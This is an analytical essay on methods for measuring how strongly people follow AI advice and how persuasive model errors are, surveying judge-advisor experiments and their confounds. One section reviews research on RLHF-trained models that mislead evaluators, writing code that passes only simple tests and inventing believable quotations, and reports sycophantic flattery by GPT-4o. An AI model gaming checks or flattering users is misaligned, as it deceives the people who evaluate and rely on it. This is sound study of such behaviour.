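Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific. Each person answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the contents of two jars, one with 403 chickpeas and the other with 856 jellybeans. The researchers had generated all the advice in advance. The advice on the LSAT questions was right half the time, and the advice on the jars came at five levels, from very low to very high.

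The researchers randomly assigned people to ordinary advice, which stated an answer and explained it, or to one of three interventions meant to prevent blind trust. One added a disclaimer telling people to verify the information. Another used red or pink to highlight words to which the model had given a low probability. The third left the answer implicit, so people had to work it out from the model's argument or finish its calculation.

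On the LSAT questions, people were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it. If they had always followed whichever party was right, they would have reached 62.1%. The next table gives the switch rates and the resulting truth advantage in each group:

| LSAT advice | Switch rate, correct advice | Switch rate, wrong advice | ARR | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.66 | 0.56 | 1.17 | 0.10 |
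| With disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.44 | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.38 | 1.35 | 0.14 |
| With answer left implicit | 0.58 | 0.37 | 1.54 | 0.21 |

Leaving the answer implicit worked best at reducing reliance on wrong advice. But people who got implicit or highlighted advice also followed correct advice less often, though not significantly so. The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly raised the ARR. That is a surprisingly good result for a fixed sentence, but it rests on two questions, and no intervention significantly improved the ARR with the jars.

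The LSAT results also suggest that people had little sense of when they were going wrong. Across all the groups, their confidence rose more after a bad decision about whether to follow the model than after a good one.

### How much movement counts as reliance

With the jars, the share of people who count as following the advice depends on how far they have to move. The thresholds that Bo and colleagues used, WOAs of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, also affect how well an intervention seems to work:

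| Threshold | Ordinary, good advice | Ordinary, bad advice | Implicit, good advice | Implicit, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOA above 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| WOA above 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| WOA above 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

At the lowest threshold, leaving the answer implicit cut the share of people who followed bad advice from 85% to 57%, but at the highest threshold it had no effect. The disclaimer significantly reduced the share only at the highest threshold, from 32% to 21%. A researcher who used only one threshold could have recommended either intervention, depending on which threshold they picked.

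The threshold also changes how well people seem to tell good advice from bad. With ordinary advice, the truth advantage is 0.06 at the lowest threshold, 0.19 at the middle one and 0.15 at the highest. The ARR rises at each step, from 1.07 to 1.32 to 1.45, because it is a ratio and the share of people following bad advice shrinks as the threshold rises.

Wrong numerical advice can still improve a judge's estimate. Suppose a jar holds 403 chickpeas, a judge guesses 200 and the model outputs 300. Adopting the model's answer would reduce the judge's error from 203 to 103. Bo and colleagues therefore call numerical advice good if following it would improve the estimate.

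Advice can help even when it is less accurate than the judge's own answer. If the correct answer is 403, a judge who says 350 is off by 53 and a model that says 480 is off by 77. They err in opposite directions, so the midpoint of 415 is off by only 12. The judge ends up less accurate than she started only if she moves more than about 80% of the way to the model's answer. An average WOA for all wrong advice would combine cases like this with cases where any movement toward the advice does harm, which is another reason to report the change in error alongside WOA.

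### Following too often and following at the wrong times

People can adopt many wrong answers from a model because they follow it too often or because they follow it on the wrong questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues separate these two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They define the reliance level as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideally rational judge who has the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are each right in each kind of case.

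For example, suppose people disagree with a model on 100 true-or-false questions and earn a point for each correct final answer. Sixty questions are about arithmetic, and on these the model is right 90% of the time. The other 40 are about the judges' home town, and on these it is right only 30% of the time. The framework uses four scores:

- The rational baseline is the better of always following the model and never following it. Always following it earns 54 + 12 = 66 points.
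- The rational benchmark is the score of the ideal judge, who follows the model on arithmetic and keeps her own answers about the town. She earns 54 + 28 = 82 points and has a reliance level of 60%.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the model as often as the real judges do. If they follow it on 70 questions, the best choice is all 60 arithmetic questions and 10 about the town, for 54 + 3 + 21 = 78 points.
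- The behavioural score is what the judges actually earn. If they follow the model 70% of the time on both kinds of question, they earn 56.4 points.

The benchmark is 16 points above the baseline, and Guo and colleagues divide each loss by that difference. The reliance loss, from following the model too often, is (82 − 78) / 16 = 0.25. The discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong questions, is (78 − 56.4) / 16 = 1.35. Helping these judges recognize which answers to distrust would therefore improve their accuracy far more than telling them to trust the model a little less.

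The example also shows why we can't blame judges for every wrong answer they adopt. The ideal judge adopts six, because the model is wrong on six arithmetic questions and she can't tell which. The real judges adopt about 24. Overreliance is usually defined by the outcome, so even the ideal judge overrelies six times. Guo and colleagues define it by the strategy instead, so people overrely only when their reliance level is above the ideal judge's.

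This distinction changed the interpretation of three earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations didn't improve people's answers to LSAT questions because they made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the harm came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal judge would have gained little by overruling it. When Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. This is further evidence that asking for an initial answer affects how people use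 advice.

The framework covers only a choice between two answers, not a compromise between them. The ideal judge's score is also hard to estimate when every question is a different piece of text, because there are no repeated cases from which to learn how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound by treating each case as fully predictable, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases.

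### Choosing a score for persuasive errors

At least three scores could serve as the main result of a study of AI errors: the WOA or switch rate for wrong advice, the truth advantage, and the number of correct answers that people lose. They can rank the same two models differently. Suppose judges answer 1,000 true-or-false questions and get 600 right on their own. Each model is wrong on 10% of the questions, equally often where the judges are right and where they are wrong. People follow model A readily and model B more cautiously:

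| | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate, correct advice | 0.80 | 0.45 | B |
| Switch rate, wrong advice | 0.55 | 0.30 | A |
| Truth advantage | 0.25 | 0.15 | B |
| Correct answers lost | 33 | 18 | A |
| Correct answers gained | 288 | 162 | B |
| Net change in correct answers | +255 | +144 | B |

The losses come from the 60 questions on which the judges were right and the model was wrong. Judges switched away from their correct answer on 55% of these questions with model A and 30% with model B. The switch rate for wrong advice measures how strongly a model's errors persuade people, and A is worse on it. Someone deciding which model to give people would probably still prefer A, unless losing a correct answer does much more harm than gaining one does good.

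The truth advantage measures only how well people's reliance tracks the truth. It should not be reported alone, because it is zero both for a model that nobody believes and for one that everybody believes. Switch rates of 0.9 and 0.8 also give the same truth advantage as 0.2 and 0.1, although the first model's errors persuade eight times as many people. The ARR distorts the comparison in a different way, giving 1.1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers have reported reliance on good and bad advice as a sum, a ratio and a pair of separate numbers. Reporting the pair is safest, because readers can calculate the others from it.

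The truth advantage on two-option questions can also be misleading, because the switch rate for wrong advice comes from judges who started out right and the rate for correct advice comes from judges who started out wrong. Suppose confident judges switch 20% of the time and unsure judges 60%, whether or not the advice is true. If 70% of the judges who start out right are confident, the switch rate for wrong advice is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. If only 30% of those who start out wrong are confident, the rate for correct advice is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. The truth advantage appears to be 0.16, even though the truth of the advice had no effect on whether judges switched.

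The figure returns to zero when we compare confident judges only with other confident judges, and unsure judges only with other unsure judges. An average can also hide a real effect in one group. Jones and colleagues, for example, found a truth advantage only among people who were already very confident. Researchers should therefore compute the truth advantage at each level of initial confidence, preferably on the same questions, before averaging.

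### How often the advisor is wrong in the test

Experimenters often make half the advice wrong to collect enough reactions to errors. If a model erred on only 5% of questions, 400 people answering four questions each would see about 80 wrong answers in total, and some of those would match what the person already believed. But an advisor that is wrong half the time deserves a different level of trust from one that is usually right.

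Suppose a judge is right on 60% of true-or-false questions and a model is right on 90%, with independent errors. They disagree on 42% of the questions, and the model is right in 86% of those disagreements. If she has no other clue, she should always switch to the model's answer when they disagree, which means adopting all of its errors in those cases. If the experimenter makes the model wrong half the time, it is right in only 40% of the disagreements, and she should never switch. If she still switched every time, she would seem grossly overreliant in the experiment, even though the same habit serves her well in ordinary use.

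Participants can't easily adjust to the artificial error rate. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, each person saw only four pieces of advice, too few to learn how often the model was wrong. It was therefore reasonable for them to rely on whatever trust they already had in chatbots. The researchers warn that their mix of advice doesn't represent GPT-4o's real accuracy and that participants' overall performance doesn't realistically measure how useful the model is.

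The error rate can also reverse a comparison between models. If models A and B were each wrong on half of the 1,000 questions and judges' switch rates stayed the same, judges would lose 165 correct answers and gain 160 with A, a net loss of 5. With B, they would lose 90 and gain 90. B would score higher, although A is much more helpful when both models are wrong on only 10% of the questions.

Researchers can still use a test in which half the advice is wrong if they measure the switch rates for correct and wrong advice separately, then combine them using the model's real error rate, as in the table for models A and B. This assumes that if errors were rarer, people would still follow each kind of advice as often as they did in the test. That is plausible when people answer a few questions and never learn the results, but less so over a long session in which they catch several errors and begin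 to distrust everything the model says.

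## Question difficulty and the person's initial confidence

A model tends to make its mistakes on hard questions, and people follow advice more readily when a question is hard. An experimenter who compares reactions to the model's wrong answers with reactions to its correct ones may therefore be comparing hard questions with easy ones.

### Experiments that varied difficulty

Gino and Moore's *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006; journal version 2007) reports two studies in which people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones. The pattern held whether people received the advice automatically or had to seek it out. If that is right, the discounting of advice that psychologists usually observe depends partly on how hard their questions are.

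The evidence has since become doubtful. Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's co-authors record who handled the data in their joint work. On its page for this paper, Don Moore wrote in November 2024 that he believed Gino had collected, entered and analysed the data. He never had the raw data himself. He added that a replication had failed to confirm the results and that he was unsure what to think about the paper's claims.

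Harvey and Fischer's cattle experiment varied the judges' training and the importance of each judgment, but not the difficulty of the questions, so it can't show directly how difficulty affects advice-taking. They found in *Taking advice* that judges took more advice from advisors more experienced than themselves, and that the amount depended on the difference in experience. A hard question could have a similar effect if it makes people feel that the advisor knows more than they do.

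Better evidence comes from three preregistered experiments by Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. Participants estimated the number of people in ten photographs of crowds, which ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Each easy picture was an enlarged lower corner of a hard one, so the two showed the same scene. The researchers described the advice either as the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or as the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number.

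In the first experiment, with 530 people, WOA was about 0.15 higher on the hard pictures. In all three experiments, the increase with difficulty was slightly larger, by just under 0.04, when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. This suggests that difficulty will matter at least as much with an AI advisor as with a human one, although these participants saw only numbers, with no explanations.

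### Why hard questions make people easier to move

The simplest explanation for the effect of difficulty is that people are less sure of their answers to hard questions. Participants in the crowd experiments were less confident and less accurate on the hard pictures. When Bogert and colleagues added a full set of control variables, including initial confidence, the effect of difficulty in the first experiment fell to 0.08. Lower confidence may therefore explain part of the effect. It could explain more than this drop suggests, because a four-point scale is a crude measure of confidence.

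People may also know too little to recognize a bad answer. For example, it is much harder to tell 2,000 people from 4,000 than to tell 20 from 40. The third experiment came close to testing this by making half the advice 100% too high. On easy pictures, WOA was higher for correct advice than for false advice, by about 0.11 when participants were told the advice came from a crowd and about 0.15 when they were told it came from an algorithm. On hard pictures, the advantage of correct advice was about 0.15 smaller. Adding up the coefficients shows that participants gave an algorithm's false advice roughly as much weight as its correct advice on hard pictures.

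These two explanations have different consequences for a study of AI errors. Low confidence alone would make people give more weight to both true and false advice, leaving the truth advantage unchanged. A lack of knowledge would reduce the truth advantage. In that case, people are less likely to catch the model's errors on hard questions, so difficulty is more than a nuisance to remove from the data.

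A third possibility is that people rely on the advisor to save effort when a question is tiring. The crowd experiments offer little support for this, since participants spent longer on the hard pictures, though time is only a rough measure of how carefully they examined the advice. Effort could still matter in other tasks. A judge who knows that advice is coming may enter a rough first guess for a long calculation and think carefully only afterwards. Her WOA would then be high even if the model's argument had not impressed her.

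### How difficulty creates a false result

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and people's reactions depend only on difficulty. They give its answers a weight of 0.2 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones, whether or not the answer is correct:

| | Questions | WOA | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 0.2 | 4 | 76 |
| Hard | 20 | 0.6 | 10 | 10 |

The average weights are:

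WOA on errors = (4 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6) / 14 ≈ 0.49

WOA on correct answers = (76 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6) / 86 ≈ 0.25

Correctness made no difference to how persuasive the model's answers were at either level of difficulty. Its errors still appear twice as persuasive as its correct answers overall, because 10 of the 14 errors were on hard questions, compared with 10 of the 86 correct answers.

The same mixture can hide people's ability to detect errors. If they gave wrong answers 0.1 less weight than correct ones at both levels, the average for errors would be 0.39, still well above 0.25. The researcher would report that people favored wrong answers, even though they gave correct answers more weight on every kind of question.

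It can also make an improved model look worse. Suppose the developer fixes the four easy errors and changes nothing else. The average WOA on the model's errors rises from 0.49 to 0.6, because only the hard ones are left. Anyone comparing the two versions by that average would conclude that the new version's errors are more persuasive, even though it makes fewer errors and each remaining one is as persuasive as before.

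Raees and Papangelis observe that studies of reliance on AI often leave task difficulty out of their measures, even though people without expertise tend to rely more on AI as tasks become more complex.

### Measuring difficulty and balancing the questions

One remedy is to measure difficulty beforehand by giving the questions to a separate group of people, without advice, and then compare wrong and correct advice on questions of similar difficulty. In the example, this gives a truth advantage of zero at each difficulty level. The group should be separate because the judges' own answers help determine who disagrees with the model and how far they can move. A difficulty measure based on those answers would therefore be partly tied to the outcome it is meant to explain.

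Such measurements are never exact. If 30 people answer a question and half get it right, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Questions within a broad category also differ in difficulty, and the model may fail on the hardest of the "hard" questions. Accuracy also doesn't show how confident people are. Half the group might get a true-or-false question right because everyone is guessing, or because half know the answer and the other half firmly believe a myth. Advice will probably have very different effects in those two cases, so the group should report its confidence too.

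A stronger remedy is to randomly give some judges the correct answer to a question and others a wrong one, so that each question contributes equally to both averages. In the example, both averages would be 0.28. But a model that reliably gets a question right produces no natural error to show, and one that always gets it wrong produces no natural correct answer. The experimenter must then either use questions on which the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, or tell the model which answer to defend. The first option leaves out the mistakes that the model makes every time, which may be the ones it argues for most fluently.

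On two-option questions, random assignment doesn't remove the difference between judges who start out right and those who start out wrong. Matching them on initial confidence helps, but confidence ratings are noisy. Suppose that half of the variance in ratings is momentary noise, and that average confidence is 75 among judges who start out right and 55 among those who start out wrong. If we match the groups on a rating of 80, our best guess at their underlying confidence is 77.5 for the first group and 67.5 for the second. The second group is still 10 points less confident, so it might switch more often even if the truth of the advice had no effect.

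The regression by Rebholz and colleagues includes a separate term for each question and treats questions as a random factor. This keeps researchers from overstating their precision when they have many judges but few questions. If the truth advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, a study with 20 questions has a standard error of at least 0.2 / √20 = 0.045, whether it has 100 participants or 100,000. With five questions, the minimum doubles to 0.09.

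But a random factor doesn't remove the bias in the worked example. Each of those questions comes with only right advice or only wrong advice, so the regression can't separate the effect of a hard question from the effect of wrong advice. It would still estimate a gap of about 0.24 in favour of the errors, roughly six times its standard error. To remove the bias, the researcher also has to include difficulty in the regression or vary the advice within each question.

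### Choosing questions by a person's own confidence

To test whether an AI can weaken firm beliefs, an experimenter might ask each person 20 questions and then have the model dispute the answer that the person rated most confidently. This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean. An unusually high confidence rating is partly due to chance, such as a passing mood or a careless movement of the slider, so the next rating would probably be lower even if the model had no effect.

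Suppose a person's average confidence is 60 and half of the variance in her ratings is momentary noise. She rates one answer at 90, which is 30 points above her average. If a researcher asks again without giving any advice, her expected rating is 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 75. A researcher who showed her the model's argument before asking again might credit the argument with the entire expected 15-point drop.

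Choosing her least confident answer creates the opposite error. A rating of 30 would rise to 45 on average, so an argument against her answer might seem to have made her surer of it. Switch rates are affected too, because some people with high ratings were never as committed to their answers as they appeared.

The experimenter can avoid most of this by asking for confidence twice before the advice, using the first rating to choose the question and the second as the baseline for measuring change. It also helps to include a control group that gets no advice but whose questions are chosen in the same way. Any fall in that group's confidence shows how much confidence would have fallen without advice.

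### Questions that are hard for people and questions that are hard for models

The false result in the worked example depends on the same questions being hard for both the model and the judges. If the model had erred on 10% of the questions at each difficulty level, getting eight easy questions and two hard ones wrong, the average WOA would have been 0.28 for both errors and correct answers. An evaluation therefore needs to measure difficulty separately for people and for the model.

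Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured question difficulty and initial confidence in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Teams of up to three players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. The question writers looked for different weaknesses in people and AI. People had trouble with precise facts and with linking distant subjects, while the AI agents had trouble with cultural knowledge and indirect references. The researchers could then sort the questions into harder for people, harder for AI, hard for both or balanced.

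People can easily catch a wrong answer about something they know well, even if the question is hard for the model. The most dangerous errors are likely to be on questions that are hard for both the model and the judge, because the model often gets them wrong and the judge knows too little to notice. Measurements of which questions are hard for a model also go out of date. The tournament's agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models would fail on different questions.

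Expertise changes which questions are hard, so the people who help measure difficulty should resemble the judges. A question about drug doses that is hard for the public may be routine for a pharmacist. Experts also tend to resist advice more, as Yaniv found with his better-informed students. This protects them from bad advice but can also lead them to reject good advice. Gor and colleagues found that the trivia teams lost more by ignoring good suggestions (3.9% underreliance) than by believing bad ones (1.7% overreliance). When one AI teammate repeated a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%. Skilled teams were especially prone to this, apparently because they trusted their first answers too much. Replacing ordinary participants with experts would therefore probably lower the measured persuasiveness of an AI's errors, but it would not guarantee better decisions.

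### Why people sometimes keep their view

In September 2026, University of Michigan researchers reported that people tend to hold their view when an AI disagrees with them. This seems to conflict with experiments in which many people switched. In the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues, 56% of people who disagreed with ordinary wrong advice adopted it. Jones and colleagues found that 61% of people who disagreed with an assistant on the final question switched to its answer, even though it had often been wrong before.

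Prior conviction could explain the difference. Suppose people switch 15% of the time when they are firmly convinced and 60% of the time when they are unsure. If 90% of the participants in a study are convinced, the overall switch rate is about 20%. If only 20% are convinced, the overall rate is 51%, even though the AI and the switch rate within each group are the same. Difficult reasoning questions resemble the second case. Most first answers to the LSAT questions were wrong, and few people can have had long-standing beliefs about which option was correct.

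*Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, offers some independent support for this explanation. It describes three experiments in which people tended to dismiss contradictory AI suggestions when their own expectations had been confirmed, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning.

Persuasion may also depend on whether people can reply. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI. The difference disappeared when they received a message they couldn't answer. A study that shows people a single opposing statement could therefore find AI less persuasive than one that lets them talk to it.

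*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person's stance from the strength of the belief. People who keep their stance may still have become less sure of it, and may change it when they meet the next objection.

An experimenter could test the explanation directly by having the same AI dispute both long-held opinions and answers to reasoning problems, then comparing people who began equally sure. If conviction explains the difference, their switch rates should be similar. If people still defended their opinions more, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps the lack of a correct answer or what they would lose by changing their minds.

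## Where the wrong answers come from and how they are argued

The wrong answers in a persuasion experiment can be a model's own mistakes, answers it was instructed to defend, or answers from a model that was rewarded in training for winning people's approval. The source of the errors affects what the result means, and so does the form of the message, because a number, an essay and a conversation may persuade people for different reasons.

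### Mistakes the model makes on its own

Natural errors matter most in an evaluation because they are the ones users encounter. They come with whatever explanation the model produces, which may be polished or contain an obvious slip. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess several models' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. The evaluators rated answers instead of revising their own, so the study has no WOA or switch rate.

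Current models rarely make natural errors on questions ordinary people can attempt. A researcher can partly get around this by screening many questions in advance. If a model is wrong on 1% of 5,000 general-knowledge questions, that gives 50 errors, enough for an experiment. But if the answer key is wrong on another 1%, the model's correct answers to those 50 questions will also look like errors, and half of the 100 apparent errors will be correct answers. Someone therefore has to check each one before showing it to people. The real errors will also be an unusual sample, probably with many trick questions and obscure facts.

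Harder questions produce more errors, but people then have little knowledge to help them resist those errors. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Its participants' initial accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. An older model also makes more errors, but it may argue for them less fluently than a current one.

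### Mistakes the experimenter orders

Assigned errors are easy to produce in any quantity. They also let the experimenter test right and wrong advice on the same question, so the errors don't cluster on hard questions. But they measure how well the model can argue for a side it has been given, and those arguments could be more or less persuasive than the ones it makes for its natural errors.

A model told to persuade can pick the best argument available and leave out caveats, whereas a model answering as accurately as it can might hedge or show a faulty calculation that the reader can spot. But Recchia and colleagues point out that a model trained to be truthful may argue poorly for something false.

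Arguments for assigned answers seem to become more persuasive as models improve. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for an assigned answer that was correct half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, so their accuracy fell. In ordinary use, a stronger model would also be right more often, so agreeing with it more often might have helped the judges.

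A researcher can use a small set of natural errors to estimate how much natural and assigned errors differ in persuasiveness. The researcher takes questions the model got wrong, tells the same model to defend the same wrong answers, and shows each version to different judges. If the natural versions get a WOA of 0.35 and the assigned versions 0.45, the instruction adds 0.1 on those questions. Applying that correction to other questions is a guess, because the model made no natural errors on them to check it against.

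### Mistakes shaped by human approval

Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots on people's ratings. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing, using small models that are now several generations old. One model answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the story in front of them. Ten programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

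The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
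| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues computed the acceptance rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which is a good way to keep difficulty from distorting the comparison. The evaluators gave no initial answers, so we can't tell how many would have chosen the wrong option anyway. But on a two-option question, both versions must have defended the same wrong option, so the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% should reflect how they argued for it.

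Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The programming model learned to write code that was hard to follow and failed the full set of tests but passed the few simple ones that evaluators wrote.

The main criticism concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut stories off after about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average story has about 5,000. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story at all. The chatbot therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly,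 but the reward model could still give higher scores to arguments that sounded good.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three training set-ups and didn't rerun the human evaluation. The original researchers defend their design in a reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say that shortened inputs are common outside the richest laboratories, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents.

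The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still holds despite the criticism. The same wrong answer can therefore become much more persuasive when a model argues for it differently. But the criticism makes it doubtful that a well-run version of the training would produce such a large effect, or any effect, on those questions.

There is firmer evidence that training on approval makes models agree with their users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, praised a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this tendency to flaws in human feedback. Models became more agreeable during training when the learned reward favored agreement, and the paper proposes a correction that prevents this increase.

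Judge-advisor experiments miss the mistakes that judge and advisor share. An agreeable model that sees the judge's wrong initial answer may endorse it, which adds to these shared mistakes. Experimenters who want to measure how the model's own errors influence people should hide the initial answer from the model. In a separate condition, they could show the model that answer to measure how often it changes a correct answer to match the judge's mistake.

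### Separating the parts of a message

Suppose judges move halfway toward a chatbot's wrong number after talking with it. Some of that movement might have happened if they had seen the same number on a lottery ticket. Some may come from knowing that an AI produced it, some from its reasons, and some from the conversation. To separate these influences, an experimenter can show the same wrong number to different groups and add one ingredient at a time. The scores in this example are invented:

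| What the group sees | Average WOA | What the change from the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| A number described as random | 0.08 | Seeing any number (compared with 0 for no movement) |
| A bare answer from "another participant" | 0.25 | Believing that someone meant it as an answer |
| The same bare answer from "an AI model" | 0.30 | Believing that the source is an AI |
| The AI's answer with a fixed written explanation | 0.45 | Reading reasons |
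| A live conversation with the AI | 0.50 | Conversing |

Reasons and conversation together account for only 0.20 of the final 0.50. Researchers who tested only the conversation might attribute the full 0.50 to the model's arguments.

The effects of an explanation and an AI label can depend on which is added first. An explanation raises the WOA from 0.30 to 0.45 when people believe an AI wrote it. If the same explanation raised it from 0.25 to only 0.35 under a person's name, it would add 0.15 with the AI label and 0.10 with the person's name, and switching to the AI label would add 0.05 for a bare answer and 0.10 for an explained one. The experimenter therefore needs to test explanations under both labels.

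The last step needs care because a live model writes something different for each person. It may present better evidence or sound more certain in conversation than in the fixed text. One solution is to save each conversation and show the transcript to a second judge who gave the same initial answer. Both judges then read the same words, but only one can reply. Jones and colleagues tested a broader comparison, between a conversation and a bare answer.

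Two-option questions have no random number to show. The nearest equivalent is to highlight an option and tell people that the computer chose it at random.

### Numbers that people know are useless

The random-number control is necessary because people have trouble ignoring even an irrelevant number. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), described in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025), participants watched a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. Such anchoring can keep people close to their own first answer or pull them toward the advice.

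Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, ran four experiments in which they gave judges advice and told them it was useless. The judges still shifted their estimates toward it, even after the researchers accounted for how much the judges had meant to use it. The usual finding that people give advice too little weight therefore reverses when the advice is bad enough, because the best weight for useless advice is 0 and people give it more. Schultze (2010), in his dissertation *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, had found the same effect with numbers he described as random and computer-generated. He attributed it partly to people misjudging how informative the numbers were, and partly to people testing a number by looking for reasons it might be right, which brings to mind knowledge that fits it.

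Telling people that a chatbot is unreliable may therefore not be enough to protect them from its wrong numbers. Schultze and colleagues also found that anchoring was equally strong for good and bad advice. If that holds for AI advisors, anchoring raises the WOA on true and false answers about equally, at least when both are equally far from the judge's own answer. It would then inflate the measured persuasiveness of errors but have little effect on the truth advantage.

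Anchoring explains only part of the effect of advice. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same numbers either as advice on the question or as arbitrary values in four experiments. People gave the arbitrary values some weight, but less than they gave the advice. Their confidence was related to how much they used the number only when they thought it was advice. Recording confidence can therefore give experimenters a clue about whether judges are treating a number as evidence or only anchoring on it, since a judge who is only anchoring has no reason to become more confident.

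Without the control, researchers can mistake sensible trust for anchoring. Collins discusses experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and selected practice examples to match. In the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%, and described people's tendency to follow the wrong ones as anchoring bias. Collins objects that the participants had been given good reason to trust the AI. They could have avoided being misled by its errors only by ignoring it altogether, which would have meant losing the benefit of its correct answers. A group that saw the same predictions described as coin tosses would have shown how much of the effect was anchoring.

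### Knowing that the advice comes from an AI

Researchers have reported opposite reactions to advice from algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion in 2015. Their participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm, which they called algorithm appreciation.

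These results don't directly contradict each other, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail before choosing between two forecasters, while Logg's mostly hadn't seen how accurate the advice was and could adopt as much of it as they liked. But feedback can't explain every difference. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites an experiment in which people moved less toward a number when they thought it was statistical advice than when they thought it came from a person. In Hütter and Fiedler's experiments, it made no difference whether the source was a person or a computer.

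People can also accept an algorithm and then make its answers worse. In another study, from 2018, the Dietvorst team found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. Collins analysed the data and found that participants who could change ten of the forecasts made larger errors than the model alone.

All of these experiments predate ChatGPT. Participants who read "an algorithm" may have thought of a spreadsheet, where they would now think of a chatbot, so an evaluation has to measure the label's effect again. The standard method is to put different labels on the same advice, which misleads some participants about its source. For answers given without an argument, a researcher can avoid deception by collecting wrong answers that both a person and the model actually gave, so that either label is true.

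### Reading arguments and checking them

Recchia and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on what happens when people read a model's reasons and question it. In both of their studies, they told participants that the model was usually but not always correct.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They began by choosing an answer and stating how likely it was to be right. Half then read two arguments by a language model, one for each option. Everyone then had an open-ended conversation with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and gave a final answer and probability. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 each question in advance and recorded its answer, which they call its guess. They gave each person three questions on which the guess was right and one on which it was wrong.

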